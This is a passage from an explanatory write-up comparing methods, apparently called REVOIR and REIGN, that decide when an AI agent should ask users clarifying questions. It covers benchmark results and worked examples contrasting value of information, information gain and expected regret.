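REVOIR's main advantage was that it stopped asking questions sooner. When the two methods asked roughly the same number of questions, REVOIR's answers scored only about 0.01 higher (for example, 0.537 against 0.526 with two questions each). That is about a tenth of the difference in score between answering directly and knowing the correct answer.

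Part of the difference in the number of questions comes from how the researchers scaled entropy in REIGN. They rescaled it to run from 0 to 1 so they could weigh it against message costs, and a different scale would have made REIGN stop earlier or later.

REVOIR also asked fewer questions when the user could correct its answer, averaging 2.0 instead of 4.2, because a wrong guess does less harm when it is easy to correct. REIGN's average hardly changed, at 6.3 and 6.2.

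With GPT-5.4-mini, REIGN and a method that asked until entropy fell below a threshold came close to REVOIR's answer scores but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions. With Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, answering directly after some reasoning beat every method that asked questions. The model wrote long answers that covered several interpretations, and the grading did not penalise length. Covering every interpretation can be a good alternative to asking when the output is a short text, but an agent that has to return one cleaned customer list can't do this.

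The researchers also compared the grading with human judgments. People shown two answers to the same question preferred one in 57 of 96 cases, and the automatic grade matched 41 of those preferences. This supports the grading in general but gives little reason to rely on differences of 0.01.

The second test, ADAPT, involved preparing breakfast for simulated users with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. Given example profiles of other users, REVOIR satisfied 56% of new users' preferences after about two questions. A model trained to ask questions satisfied 43% after nearly ten, and a model that always asked satisfied 51% after 22.

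Most of this success may come from the example profiles and the belief about users' preferences. Without example profiles, REVOIR satisfied about 50% of new users' preferences when it kept a separate probability for each preference, but only 33 to 36% when it weighed complete sets of preferences. Ordinary prompting with reasoning reached 37%. ADAPT had no version that used information gain, so its results don't show whether scoring by value chose better questions.

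### What a one-step value misses

REVOIR assumes that the agent will act immediately after the next answer. Like greedy selection by information gain, it can therefore undervalue a question that only helps in combination with others. Suppose the agent is 95% sure that the user wants to merge the fields rather than delete them, either mistake carries a penalty of 10, and one reply in ten is wrong. If the user says "delete", merging still has a probability of 68%, so the agent merges whatever the reply. The question has an expected information gain of 0.115 bits, but its value is zero. Two independent replies of "delete" would make deletion 81% likely and change the decision, but an agent that looks only one question ahead has no reason to ask the first question.

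A one-step value can also fail to distinguish a good first question from a poor one. Suppose all eight interpretations give different files and only a completely correct file is useful. If the agent acts after one answer, it has a 25% chance of success whether it asks question A or question B. But if it can ask question C next, starting with A guarantees success, while starting with B gives only a 62.5% chance. Information gain is higher for A from the start, at 1 bit compared with 0.544 bits for B.

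### Choosing between the scores

Information gain is preferable when the agent can't estimate rewards well. Suppose asking which record to keep carries a penalty of 1, and the agent assumes that keeping the wrong one also carries a penalty of 1. The true penalty for keeping the wrong record is 20, because only the oldest record shows that the customer agreed to receive emails. An agent that scores questions by value would skip this question and incur an average penalty of 10. An agent that scores by information gain would not rank it below the question about fields.

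It also suits answers that the user may need again. Question A has no value for a file where both definitions give the same result, but the answer could settle how to clean every later list. A value calculated for this file alone leaves out that benefit, and the agent may not be able to predict the later uses.

Output entropy is a better choice when the agent can run every interpretation and the user needs only this result. The value of information is best when some mistakes would be much worse than others, the agent can estimate how bad each would be, and it expects to act soon after the answer, for example by permanently deleting fields.

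An agent can also use information gain to choose its questions and expected regret to decide when to stop. Suppose each question carries a penalty of 1 and the user has already settled what to do with the fields, which leaves the agent with an expected regret of 0.5. Even a perfect answer would reduce regret by less than the penalty for asking, so the agent should clean the list. REVOIR's tests did not include this combination.
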